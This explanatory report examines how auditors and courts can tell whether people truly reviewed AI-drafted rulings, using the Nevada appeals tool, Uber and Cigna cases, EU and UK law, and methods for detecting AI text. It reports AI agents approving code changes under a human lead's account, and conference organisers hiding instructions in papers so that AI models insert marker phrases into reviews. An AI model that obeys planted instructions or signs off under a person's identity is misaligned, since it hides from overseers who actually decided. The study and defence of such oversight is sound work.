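# Verifying that a human exercised independent judgment over AI-drafted reasoning

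## What the claim means and what would prove it

Verifying human review means finding out whether the person who signed an AI-written text actually judged the case. The question arises wherever software supplies a decision and the reasons for it and a professional takes responsibility for both, as in benefit appeals, asylum claims, medical notes, court rulings, reviews of scientific papers and changes to computer programs. Institutions that work this way usually promise "meaningful human oversight", the legal and policy claim that a person with time, competence and authority assessed the software's output.

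Suppose Nevada's employment agency refuses unemployment benefits to a warehouse worker who lost his job, and he appeals. A referee, the agency official who decides such appeals, holds the hearing. A Google-run AI tool then processes the transcript, the documents and the relevant Nevada law, and about five minutes later it produces a ruling that upholds the refusal, with reasons. The referee opens the ruling, scrolls to the end and signs it, and the worker receives a refusal in the referee's name.

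The worker and this referee are fictional, but The Nevada Independent described the procedure in March 2026, in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, when Nevada DETR was weeks away from using the tool. A referee must sign off on every ruling before it goes out, and an agency spokesperson said the review could add 10 to 30 minutes. "We have to have human review with everything that we do," the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, told the paper. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for a government technology award, goes further and states that referees "retain complete decision-making authority". Referees have that authority whether or not they use it, so the worker would want to know whether the referee used it on his case.

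The ruling in this scene stands for an AI draft, which is text, along with its reasons or recommendation, that an AI wrote for a person to approve, change or reject. The referee stands for the reviewer, the person who signs or approves the draft, whatever their profession.

### Why written reasons used to be evidence of thought

Before AI drafting, a written ruling was itself some evidence of human judgment, because somebody had to write the reasons and writing them took thought. The Supreme Court of Canada observed in *Vavilov*, its 2019 judgment on how courts should review officials' decisions, that drafting reasons pushes decision makers to examine their own thinking more carefully (quoted in *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*). The Court borrowed a judge's phrase for this effect, "the discipline of reasons".

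A duty to write reasons can make an official deliberate, and the finished text can show outsiders that the official did so. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, point out that institutions rarely had to say which of these effects they wanted. Their example is "hard look" review, under which American courts expect agencies to justify regulations in detail. Some scholars value the requirement because drafting forces an agency to think. Others value it because a thorough record takes substantial resources to produce, so an agency that produces one must care about the policy. As long as nobody could get the text without doing the work, both groups could rely on the same document.

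In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) explain why people could once soundly infer thought from text. Their term "mental proof" means an observable act that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind, and they describe two ways it can work. In costly signalling, an act is informative because people who lack the relevant quality would find it too hard to fake. In proof of knowledge, a person does something that would be very hard without knowing a certain thing. A reasoned refusal used to work in both ways. A referee who had ignored the file would have needed nearly as much effort to invent a convincing ruling as to write an honest one, and would probably have got the dates wrong.

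AI drafting removes both supports. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that a signal can survive if a technology makes the act easier for everyone by the same proportion, because some difference in effort remains. The signal fails when careless people can perform the act as easily as careful ones. In Nevada, the tool produces the same five-minute ruling, with the same dates, whether or not the referee has studied the file. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that the mere availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence, so the loss extends to referees who write every word themselves. Disclosure does little to fix this. Xexéo (2026) complains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that statements about AI use in academic writing usually record whether an author used AI but rarely how anyone reviewed its output.

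The remaining evidence is the signature, which was never meant to prove independent judgment. When President Obama authorised the use of an autopen, a signing machine, to sign legislation in 2011, the White House relied on a legal opinion that a president may delegate the physical act of signing but not the decision to sign. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the episode to show how signing by hand had hidden the difference between the act and the decision. An AI draft goes further than the autopen because the machine supplies the decision and the reasons, while the person still signs by hand.

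### Three claims in one sentence

"A human reviewed this decision" can mean that the decision couldn't take effect until a person acted, that a person reached an answer without using the draft, or that a person assessed the draft well enough to have rejected it if it had been wrong. Oversight requires the third. This report therefore uses "independent judgment" to mean a judgment that follows the reviewer's own assessment of the case, so that the reviewer would probably have rejected a wrong draft.

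That a human was present is the easiest claim to establish and the least useful. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is part of the process but oversees nothing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the EU AI Act as requiring more than presence, since a human must be able to override the system. But even a real power to override doesn't show that the reviewer would ever notice a reason to use it.

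A referee can judge independently without first forming an unaided view, and forming one doesn't guarantee independence. The case for an unaided view rests on two real risks. Anchoring is the pull of a first figure or answer on a person's later judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Neither can affect someone who has never seen the draft. But a referee could write down "eligible" in the morning, read a confidently worded draft refusal after lunch and give way to it for no good reason, issuing the wrong decision. Another might read the draft first, go back through the transcript line by line and reject the draft. Requiring an unaided view in every case would also use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save, since a ruling without AI takes Nevada's referees anywhere from ten minutes to several hours.

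Oversight is meant to stop wrong drafts, so independent judgment is a counterfactual matter. If the warehouse worker's draft was correct, the referee was right to sign it, and the referee's independence consists in what they would have done with a different draft that never existed. Similarly, a smoke alarm's silence in a house without a fire doesn't show whether it would sound if there were one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar idea called "tracking", in which a system is under meaningful control when its behaviour responds to the human's reasons. By that standard, if the referee's reasons had supported the opposite decision, the outcome should have changed too.

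The counterfactual must specify the kind of error. During tests on old appeals, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and sometimes failed to gather information from all the documents. Sewell says the agency has fixed both faults. A referee could have caught the wrong law by looking up the citation, but could have caught a missing document only by going back to the case file, because the draft reads well without it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that reviewers can hardly recognise some errors within a document and find them only by checking the source it cites. So a referee may exercise independent judgment about the law but none about the evidence. If the employer had forged a payslip so well that no referee could have known, signing the refusal would be a mistake but not over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when the person could have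 known it was wrong.

The word "probably" also makes independence a matter of degree. The natural measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer rejects or corrects.

### Agreeing with the result and agreeing with the reasons

A referee who signs a reasoned ruling endorses both the result and the reasons. The referee may be sure that the worker does not qualify because he resigned, while the draft gives misconduct as the reason. Signing it records the result the referee believes is right, but also a false account of the case. The worker will then build any further appeal against the misconduct finding, and a court will examine reasons that nobody held.

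Tests of AI tools can miss bad reasoning when the outcome is right. Nevada's contract with Google required a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the decision correct. A draft that reached the right outcome but cited the wrong statute could pass such a test. Before checking for independent judgment, an auditor has to decide whether a draft with a sound result and bad reasons counts as wrong. It should count as wrong if people can challenge the decision.

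Approval records rarely have a way to show partial agreement. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied how software changes were approved at Bashi AI, a London start-up where AI coding agents did much of the work. An engineer there approved two changes "with one precondition", that a figure that would otherwise pass as valid be fixed. The platform logged two ordinary approvals, and both changes went into the product without the fix.

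### The same record from opposite reviewers

Manji's main finding is that a recorded approval may not show who made the decision. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, Manji's team added 263 changes to its main code, excluding routine bot updates, and each had a recorded approval from someone other than its author. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but the platform recorded both the same way, and nobody kept a note of which was which. Manji concludes only that no one can now establish who made each decision, not that a human decision was missing in all 71 cases.

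The evidence comes from one small company, and the person who describes the workflow also ran it. That hardly matters here, because one case is enough to show that opposite behaviour can leave identical records. Manji recommends separate identities for agents and approval credentials that only people hold, which would show that a person gave the approval. But a referee who read the draft carefully and agreed with it would leave the same file as one who never read it, so these measures would not help in the Nevada example, where everyone knows who signed and the doubt is about what happened before the signature.

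Counting approvals does not easily solve the problem. Suppose an office handles 1,000 AI drafts, of which 20 are wrong, and, for simplicity, that reviewers never reject a correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts rejected | Wrong drafts signed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 18 | 2 | 98.2% |
| Catches 10% of errors | 2 | 18 | 99.8% |
| Reads nothing | 0 | 20 | 100% |

If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors signs nine times as many wrong decisions as one who catches 90%, but their approval rates differ by only 1.6 percentage points. The approval rate here is 1 − *e* × *c*, where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that the reviewer catches. The approval rates of a reviewer who catches every error and one who catches none therefore differ by *e*, or two percentage points.

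The formula also has two unknowns, the number of wrong drafts and the share of them that reviewers catch. An approval rate of 98.2% fits an office that catches 90% of 20 wrong drafts, but it fits equally well an office that catches 10% of 180 and signs the other 162. If we stop assuming that reviewers approve every correct draft, the rate tells us even less. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 18 drafts at random also reaches 98.2%, and on average stops fewer than one of the 20 wrong ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns for this reason against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight, and recommends reading such figures alongside a qualitative review of cases.

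Real error rates can be far above 2%. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses AI to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked, about 22%, failed. A faulty summary need not produce a wrong decision. But if drafts went wrong at that rate, a reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would approve about 80% of drafts, while one who caught 10% would approve about 98%, and the difference would be easy to see. However, offices often have little idea what their error rate is. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, reports that Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The group campaigns against the tools, but it drew its findings from ministers' answers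 and freedom-of-information responses.

Better drafts make the auditor's job harder because the approval rates of careful and idle reviewers converge as *e* falls. Careful reviewers may also become less careful. When errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) draws this pattern from earlier research on automation.

### One decision or many

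The warehouse worker wants to know whether the referee exercised independent judgment before signing one document. That is much harder to establish than whether the referee did so over a year of work, which is what a regulator or the agency's own management wants to know.

With the figures in the table, the reviewer who catches 90% of errors approves any given draft with a probability of 98.2%, and the one who reads nothing always approves it. If an auditor starts out undecided between the two, one approval should lower the probability that the reviewer is the careful one only from 50% to about 49.5%. A run of 100 approvals without a rejection is stronger evidence, since the careful reviewer would produce one about 16% of the time. Over 1,000 drafts, that chance falls below one in ten million. The auditor could then confidently rule out a 90% catch rate, provided the 2% error rate was reliable.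 The auditor still wouldn't know whether the referee read the worker's file, because careless reviewers read some files and careful ones sometimes lapse.

Arithmetic about time works in the same way. Naito's condition for substantive review is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. In a working day of seven and a half hours, a referee can review 15 rulings at 30 minutes each, or 45 at ten minutes each. A referee who signs 60 in a day must have spent less than ten minutes on some of them, but we can't tell which ones from this calculation.

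The timing of the check matters as much as its scale. An auditor who arrives afterwards can use only the records that survive. Manji could reconstruct who submitted the approvals only because transcripts of the agents' sessions still existed, and the software deletes those after about 30 days. An office that expects an audit can arrange the work to leave better evidence. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers complete their own assessment before they see the AI's, then displays the two side by side. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests a measure that takes less work: auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. An office can still draw that sample from last year's refusals, but it can't obtain a referee's independent judgment once the referee has read the AI's draft.

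## Who has to prove the review, and what courts and regulators accept

A careful referee and an idle one can leave the same file, so whoever has the burden of proof tends to lose a dispute about it. The warehouse worker never saw the referee at work, so he can't prove that the referee skipped the transcript. Nor can the agency prove that the referee read the transcript if it kept only the signature. In an ordinary civil case, the party with the burden must show that its version is more likely than not, so it loses if the record fits both versions equally well.

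A group of Uber drivers lost such a case in Amsterdam and then mostly won it on appeal, although the company described its review in much the same way both times. Uber's software had flagged possible fraud, not drafted rulings, but the courts still had to decide whether the people who approved its output had really judged it.

### The Uber judgments

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, the article in principle prohibits fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions include consent and necessity for a contract, but the person must still be able to ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators,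 counts a decision as fully automated even if employees rubber-stamp it. A company can therefore defeat an Article 22 claim by showing that a human really decided.

Uber had closed the drivers' accounts, alleging that they had posed as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or manipulated the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them, according to van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. The company told the court that its software only flagged suspected fraud. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found from this description that there had been "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

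The court didn't have to find out how anyone had reviewed a particular driver, because the drivers had not contested Uber's explanation. Under Dutch civil procedure, as Gellert and colleagues point out, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it. An Uber spokesperson nevertheless told Computer Weekly that the court had confirmed meaningful human involvement in the company's processes (*Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*). The drivers' organisations complained that the March rulings put an undue burden of proof on workers, as Vice reported in *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands*.

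In a separate case that spring, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. In *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*, the drivers' union ADCU celebrated this as the first court order to overturn an automated dismissal. But it was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not answer the claim. Neither case's outcome is good evidence of what Uber's employees did.

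Uber's description does not establish how well its two-person rule protects drivers, because that depends on how often each employee catches errors and whether the two work independently. Suppose each employee recognises a false fraud signal with probability *c*, independently of the other. An innocent driver then loses the account only if both miss the error, which happens with probability (1 − *c*)². That is 1% if each catches 90% of false signals, 81% if each catches 10%, and 100% if neither looks. If the second employee follows the first, the second review adds nothing and the probability is 1 − *c*.

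On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown its human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case. Uber had again said that two members of its risk team carried out a review after its fraud-detection software, and that their protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's own information, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the decision overturned the first court's finding on human review.

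The accounts of the judgment identify four kinds of evidence that the court looked for and did not find:

- The employees' qualifications and level of knowledge, which Uber had not made clear, according to the passage quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
- An explanation of how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- Any sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. BDK Advokati reports both this gap and the missing explanation.
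- Examples or figures of cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then decided whether to make it permanent, which WageIndicator includes in its summary.

Uber said it had interviewed the remaining driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The driver lost because the court found that the interview made human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is some evidence of human judgment, since it can give a reviewer information that the software never had. But a reviewer who has already decided can also hold one, and the court did not require proof that a good answer would have kept the account open.

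None of the four items measures how often reviewers catch false signals. A company could employ qualified staff, interview every driver and keep figures on its interviews while its staff still accepted most false signals. A team that investigated every case carefully but kept no records would also have lost. The judgment therefore establishes only that Uber failed to prove its review, not that nobody in the team's Kraków office looked at the files. The union ADCU blurs this difference in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, where it says the court found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act".

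### Who holds the evidence

Dutch law contains two rules that put the burden of proof on different parties. *Webinar Basiscursus Avg & UAvg* (Zwenne, 2023), a set of teaching slides by a Leiden law professor, presents both. Article 150 of the Dutch code of civil procedure requires the party who relies on a fact to prove it, unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. Under that rule, the drivers must prove that no human really decided. Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require an organisation that processes personal data to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. Under these articles, Uber must prove that a human did decide.

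Three weeks before the Uber appeal ruling, the Amsterdam District Court held in a case against Facebook that the GDPR departs from the ordinary burden of proof and that Facebook had to prove it had processed data lawfully. One reason was that the relevant facts lay mainly within Facebook's domain. The ruling did not settle the matter for Uber, because it came from a lower court and concerned consent and information for users rather than human review. Zwenne cites the Uber appeal ruling when asking whether the burden of proof had partly shifted, but he leaves the question open.

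The reversal doesn't establish how much the burden of proof affected the result, because the drivers also changed their arguments. In 2021 they did not contest Uber's explanation, but on appeal they argued that nobody had meaningfully intervened. Still, once they had challenged the explanation, the appeal court expected Uber to support it and did not ask the drivers to prove what had happened inside the company.

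The practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the organisation is that it chooses what its review screen records, employs the reviewers and can keep notes from the start, whereas the person affected can usually offer only suspicion. The objection is that organisations will respond by producing paperwork. If a court asks for a reviewer's reasons, an organisation can have AI draft those too. Putting the burden on the organisation decides who loses when evidence is missing, but it does not improve the available evidence.

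Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which drivers could use to show that the human review was only nominal. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's (2023) commentary on the 2023 rulings, the appeal court limited this right to fully automated decisions. On that reading, drivers must show that the human review didn't count before they can get information that could help them show it. In 2021 the District Court had also denied them the explanation because it accepted Uber's account. Metikoš criticises the narrow reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request for information in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

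Even the drivers who won struggled to get an explanation. The appeal court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, and ordered it to disclose the factors behind the decisions. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied for two drivers. According to the ADCU, which supported their case, Uber had only supplied more information about its human review and repeated its argument that the decisions were not automated. The penalties had reached €584,000 and were growing by €4,000 a day.

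### A fine for having no reviewer at all

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. It would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Complaints by 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, and the board says the company has stopped the conduct.

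The fine was for a simpler failure than the one in the 2023 judgment. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The decisions it lists are temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. It does not list permanent closures for fraud, the kind that Uber's two-person team was supposed to review.

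Uber disputes part of this. It told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. A court may have to decide whether a person took part in those closures. That is much easier to investigate than whether the person exercised independent judgment, because if an account closes the moment a rating crosses a threshold, nobody had time to intervene.

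Under the 2023 judgment, having a person approve the algorithm's decisions may not be enough, but it took four individual drivers and an appeal to establish that. A company that reads only the 2026 decision might conclude that it should simply add such a person. The Dutch authority has tried to say in advance what would be enough. It argued in a March 2025 consultation draft that human assessors need genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

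### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Review time is the main evidence in the American dispute over the health insurer Cigna, whereas the Uber courts had little information about how long anyone had spent on a review. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica described Cigna's PxDx system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. The software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna would not cover for the listed diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. Over two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

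Cigna replied that critics had misunderstood the process. It said that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that because it runs after treatment, it does not deny anyone care.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed. At that stage an American court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling doesn't establish that any doctor failed to read a file. The plaintiffs still have the burden of proof, but a surviving claim opens the way to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They could then request records that only Cigna holds.

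Ideally, those records would include a time log for each claim, but the reported average of 1.2 seconds is already substantial evidence if it is accurate. At that rate, all the doctors together spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims over two months. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a doctor could read about five words in 1.2 seconds.

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 claims. That is enough time to spend two minutes on each of 3,000 claims, but only if they spent none on the other 297,000. So at least 99% of the claims got less than two minutes of a doctor's time, however the doctors divided their hours. The log for a single claim would show whether a doctor spent at least two minutes on it.

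The same distinction would matter if the patients asked the court to certify a class, which would let one lawsuit decide many people's claims. The reason is that an average is better evidence about a shared process than about one patient's file.

If the timer ran only while the approval screen was open, it would have missed any time a doctor spent reading the file earlier in another program. Cigna could try to show that earlier reading with the other program's access records. The doctors might also have examined the matching rules closely before the software applied them. That would be medical judgment about a category of claims, but no doctor would have judged the individual patient's case.

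Logged time is also poor evidence in a reviewer's favour. If the log had shown ten minutes per claim, the doctor might have read the file or just left it open while doing something else. Even an entry of zero seconds doesn't show that the denial was wrong, since the codes may not have matched. A fabricated citation in a signed court order is different because the error is visible in the document.

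If comparing two codes is enough to settle a claim, as Cigna's defence implies, then a doctor who spends a second on it may do no harm, but the doctor's signature adds nothing. The dispute then depends on whether the insurer had promised its patients a doctor's judgment or the law required one.

### What other rules count as evidence

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes many systems used in public benefits, asylum and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

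The natural way to show compliance with these duties is with a design document, a training record or a demonstration that the override button works. Such evidence helps show whether a reviewer could have rejected a wrong draft, but very little about whether they would have. The Act comes closer to addressing what reviewers actually do in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a watch list. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the benefit of a second reviewer in the calculation above depended on the two working independently.

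The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and asylum. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore has to check which date applies to the system. The Commission's package would also rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that an organisation may automate a decision even where a human could have made it. Companies would then sometimes have less need to claim that a human had reviewed a decision.

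Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 and allows many more fully automated decisions, though it keeps tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and give them a way to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

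The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to depart from it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated. This effectively puts the burden of proof on the organisation once a pattern of agreement appears. A careful reviewer will also routinely agree if most drafts are right, so the organisation needs evidence other than its approval rate to show that the reviewer assessed them.

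In 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a *TechDispatch* paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The paper warns against assuming that adding a person makes a system safe, and it examines the conditions that person works under, including their time, training and authority and the system's design. It isn't binding law, but an auditor can use those conditions to rule out independent judgment, because a reviewer without the time or authority to reject a draft can't have exercised it.

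### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human input be meaningful. Green starts from the empirical claim that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

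Green therefore concludes that oversight policies legitimise systems that governments should perhaps not use at all. A legislature that doubts whether an algorithm is accurate or fair can approve it anyway, because a human will check the result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who signed. In Nevada, the promise of human review makes it easier to defend a tool that sometimes cited the wrong law in tests, and the referee would take the blame for a mistake the tool introduced.

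The 2026 fine gives his argument some support. Regulators imposed an enormous penalty where they found no human involved, which gives companies a strong reason to add one. If that person approves everything, the drivers are no better off and may be worse off, because under the appeal court's reading they lose their right to an explanation unless they can show that the review was empty.

Defenders of oversight rules can answer that the same law allowed three drivers to win in 2023. The court could test Uber's claim of human review, and the claim no longer protected the company when it could not support it. Without Article 22, Uber could have admitted that software closed the accounts, and the drivers would have needed another legal ground to challenge it. On this view, the mistake is accepting an organisation's description of its review as proof, as the District Court did in 2021, and the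 remedy is to demand evidence.

This reply is persuasive only where somebody enforces the demand, and most people who receive an automated refusal won't spend two years in court over it. Making the reply also means accepting Green's empirical point, because an organisation can't supply evidence of effective review if its reviewers don't catch errors.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof much earlier. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirically that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it. Before sending any worker an AI-drafted refusal, Nevada would have to test whether referees notice a wrong statute or a missing document. The test would have to resemble the real job, since a referee who catches errors in a quiet trial with ten old appeals may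 miss them at the end of a day with 40 new ones.

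## Finding out whether an AI wrote the draft

In Nevada, nobody disputes that an AI tool writes the first version of a ruling, because the agency commissioned the tool. Auditors often don't know whether an AI wrote the draft. For example, a scientist who reviews papers for a conference may paste one into a private chatbot account and submit whatever comes back. The organizers receive only the finished review, so they have to find out whether there was an AI draft before they can ask how carefully the scientist checked it.

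The signed text can contain three kinds of evidence: a style typical of AI, a statistical mark that the AI's provider built into its output, or a phrase that someone hid in the source document for an AI to repeat.

### Detectors, watermarks and hidden marks

A detector is a program that scores a finished text for features more common in AI writing. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) describe a simple one in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. In about 45,000 texts, they measured 14 features, including lexical diversity (how varied a text's vocabulary is) and entropy (how evenly it uses different words). Texts that an AI had written from scratch averaged two standard deviations above human texts on lexical diversity and one above on entropy. A formula that weighed all 14 features told AI and human texts apart about 92% of the time, although its accuracy fell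 to 79% for one model, GPT-OSS 120B.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram learn the differences between human and AI writing from large numbers of examples. General-purpose chatbots can now do the same job with only a prompt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in December 2026 on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

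One of the study's authors works for Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a similarly low rate of false alarms for Pangram 4, which flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain hardly any AI text. But it caught only 71% of the AI texts in a non-English benchmark, so an asylum office that works in several languages can't rely on the English figures.

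Watermarks require the AI provider's help. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes watermarking as a change to how a model chooses its words. In a well-known design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is split into two lists, and the model is slightly more likely to choose words from the "green" list. Anyone with the key can count the green words. If each list holds half the vocabulary, a human text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about seven, so a count of 140 would be strong evidence of the watermark. An auditor needs the key or a provider willing to run the test. A text without the watermark may still be AI-written, because it may come from another company's model or heavy rewording may have replaced the words that carried the mark.

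Whoever controls the source document can detect AI-written text without the AI provider's help. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, hid instructions in scientific papers, for example as white text on a white page. Human readers don't see the instructions, but an AI that processes the file usually follows them. One instruction told the AI to begin its review with an invented citation, which the researchers drew at random from 109,989 combinations of surname and year. On average, the citation appeared in 98.6% of the AI-written reviews, and more than 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after a second AI paraphrased them. A newer system, *SemTrace* (2026), uses true facts from the document as the mark, so detection depends on which facts the AI's text mentions.

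### The ICML 2026 reviews

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI conference, used hidden marks on all its submissions in 2026. It had two policies for peer reviewers. Policy A banned AI throughout reviewing, except for incidental uses such as spell-checking. Policy B let reviewers ask an AI to explain a paper's background and to polish the finished review. They could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors, because Policy B prohibited "delegation of judgement". Policy A applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either policy.

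The organizers took action only under Policy A. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF for any AI to use both phrases in its review. This method identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each of these reviews in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only reporting it.

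ICML deleted all 795 reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the "reciprocal reviewer" designated by each paper's authors had broken the rule. One version of the organizers' post puts the number of these reciprocal reviewers at 506, which is also the total number of people caught. In another version, Agarwal and colleagues put it at 398. ICML removed 51 people from the reviewer pool, along with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews were AI-generated.

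These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. A dictionary of 170,000 phrases allows about 14.5 billion pairs. If an honest review happened to contain ten of the phrases, they would form 45 pairs, and the chance that one of these was the pair hidden in that paper would be about three in a billion. Across roughly 80,000 such reviews, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 1 in 4,000. The chance is the same for a reviewer who naturally writes like an AI, because the organizers drew the phrases at random.

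The count is much less reliable as a measure of how many people used AI. The organizers say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the PDF to an AI and paste its answer into the form. Reviewers could find out about the hidden marks for almost the whole review period, so they could remove them or delete the phrases afterwards. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use AI was higher.

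A missing mark is therefore weak evidence of who wrote a text. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) gives the example of a student who retypes a marked homework question, so the hidden instruction never reaches the AI. The marks also have to be in place before the text is written. A benefits agency could hide phrases in its case files to learn whether referees were giving the files to unauthorised chatbots, but an auditor who arrives after the rulings would be too late to add them. People may also object to the secrecy. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, faced a backlash on social media when it hid prompts in papers under review in 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

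### The 21% estimate for ICLR 2026

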